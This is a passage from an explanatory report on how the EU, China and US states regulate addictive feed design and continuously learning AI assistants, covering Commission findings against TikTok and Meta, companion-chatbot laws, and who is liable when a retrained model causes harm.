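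Stand-alone assistants do not fit the Act's definition of a platform well, because they do not normally publish users' content to other people. An assistant's web search may count as a search engine, and search engines can have duties similar to those of platforms.

#### Cases on addictive design

By early December 2026, the European Commission had made three preliminary findings that bear on addictive design but had not issued a final decision on any of them. A preliminary finding is closer to a charge than a verdict, since the company can reply or offer commitments.

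- **TikTok, February 2026.** The finding covered infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The European Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.
- **Facebook and Instagram, July 2026.** The case against Meta concerns infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. In September, Eunews (2026) reported a Commission spokesperson as saying that the company had offered nothing that would close it.
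- **TikTok, November 2026.** European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which interacting with videos about sadness or body image brings more of them.

inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports that the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the Act as a whole and fined three companies, X, Temu and AliExpress. Meta has also made binding commitments, but they concern the reporting and removal of posts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

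The November case matters most for live adaptation because it concerns the choice of user signals. The Commission believes TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a tap on "not interested". Its proposed changes include relying more on users' stated preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal and testing the algorithm regularly, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports.

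TikTok's risk assessment shows how a company can measure the wrong thing. Isola explains that TikTok's main safeguard spreads out similar videos that are allowed but could be harmful in quantity. The company rated the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. That number doesn't show whether someone is still seeing repeated videos about dieting that the rules allow. A better assessment would count how many similar videos users see after the first one, and report the figures for the most exposed users as well as the average.

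Few people use the option without profiling. A Commission official put the share at 0.2% of TikTok's users, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). The others may prefer the personalised feed, or may never have found the switch. Either way, an operator can't cite the option as its main protection.

The same doubt applies to the proposed Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) dates the proposal to 11 November and counts nearly twenty new obligations. Users could switch off addictive features, but critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* want those features off by default. Neither this Act nor the KIDS Act, proposed in September, is law yet. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point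 out that they would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

### China and the US states

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go further than the DSA in giving users control over what a recommender has learned. Providers must offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, or an easy way to switch recommendations off. They must also let users select or delete the tags that describe them. Providers may not build models that induce addiction, and must regularly review their models, data and results. Providers able to influence public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities and update the filing when those details change.

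Separate rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have directly affected live adaptation by barring providers from training models on users' conversations without separate consent. Under such a rule, an operator needs to record permission for each training example so that it can remove a user's data from the next update when she withdraws consent. The draft would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited designing a service to replace human contact or create dependence.

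In the United States, New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 prohibits "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent, though its duties begin 180 days after the state attorney general completes the rules. The definition depends on whether a feed ranks posts using information associated with the user or her device. On a plain reading, a platform could keep learning every few minutes which clips are popular overall, but could not use a fourteen-year-old's viewing history to choose clips for her without parental consent. The trade association NetChoice has challenged a similar California law, passed the same year, on free-speech grounds.

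California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue the operator. New York's law on companion chatbots imposes comparable duties. These duties apply at all times, so an update that weakened the response to a suicidal user would create a legal problem from its first conversation.

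Lawsuits have also put pressure on companies over how they design their products. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by most US states that it had deliberately designed addictive features, though a settlement does not establish that the claims were true.

### Who is liable for what a system learns after sale

A column in the Indian newspaper Mint, by a partner at the law firm Trilegal, argues that once a developer has built safeguards that survive later training, whoever deploys the model should be strictly liable for harm, whatever precautions they took. It compares the developer to an electricity company, whose liability ends at the meter. If a clinic bought an assistant with such safeguards and continued training it on its own records, the clinic would be liable if the assistant gave a patient dangerous advice a year later.

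The argument for holding the clinic strictly liable is that it chooses the training data, which the developer may never see. A developer that had to pay for every clinic's mistakes might refuse to sell a model that learns. Strict liability would also give clinics a strong reason to be careful, and patients would not have to prove negligence involving a system that nobody fully understands.

But the condition about safeguards is very hard to meet. Even harmless training can weaken refusals, and the longest test of replay described earlier covered only three rounds. A clinic could therefore lose protections it had no way to inspect, without doing anything unusual. Putting all the liability on deployers can also be wasteful. If 500 clinics each spend £20,000 testing the same weakness, together they spend £10 million on a test the developer might have run once for £1 million. The meter also has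 no equivalent in products like Composer, where one company both builds the model and keeps retraining it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive divides liability largely according to who controls the product. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that still controls the product, for example by supplying updates, can't escape liability just because the defect appeared after the sale. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer. In the example, the clinic might be liable if its training caused the fault, and the developer might be liable if the assistant was defective because ordinary training could so easily remove its safeguards.

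This looks fairer than a fixed line at the meter, although it gives the two companies plenty to dispute. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data, so it would not compensate the man who lost part of his house deposit by following investment advice.

Both sides will need evidence about the version that caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. An operator should therefore keep checkpoints, test results and the provenance records that also help to repair damage from an attack for as long as a claim is possible.
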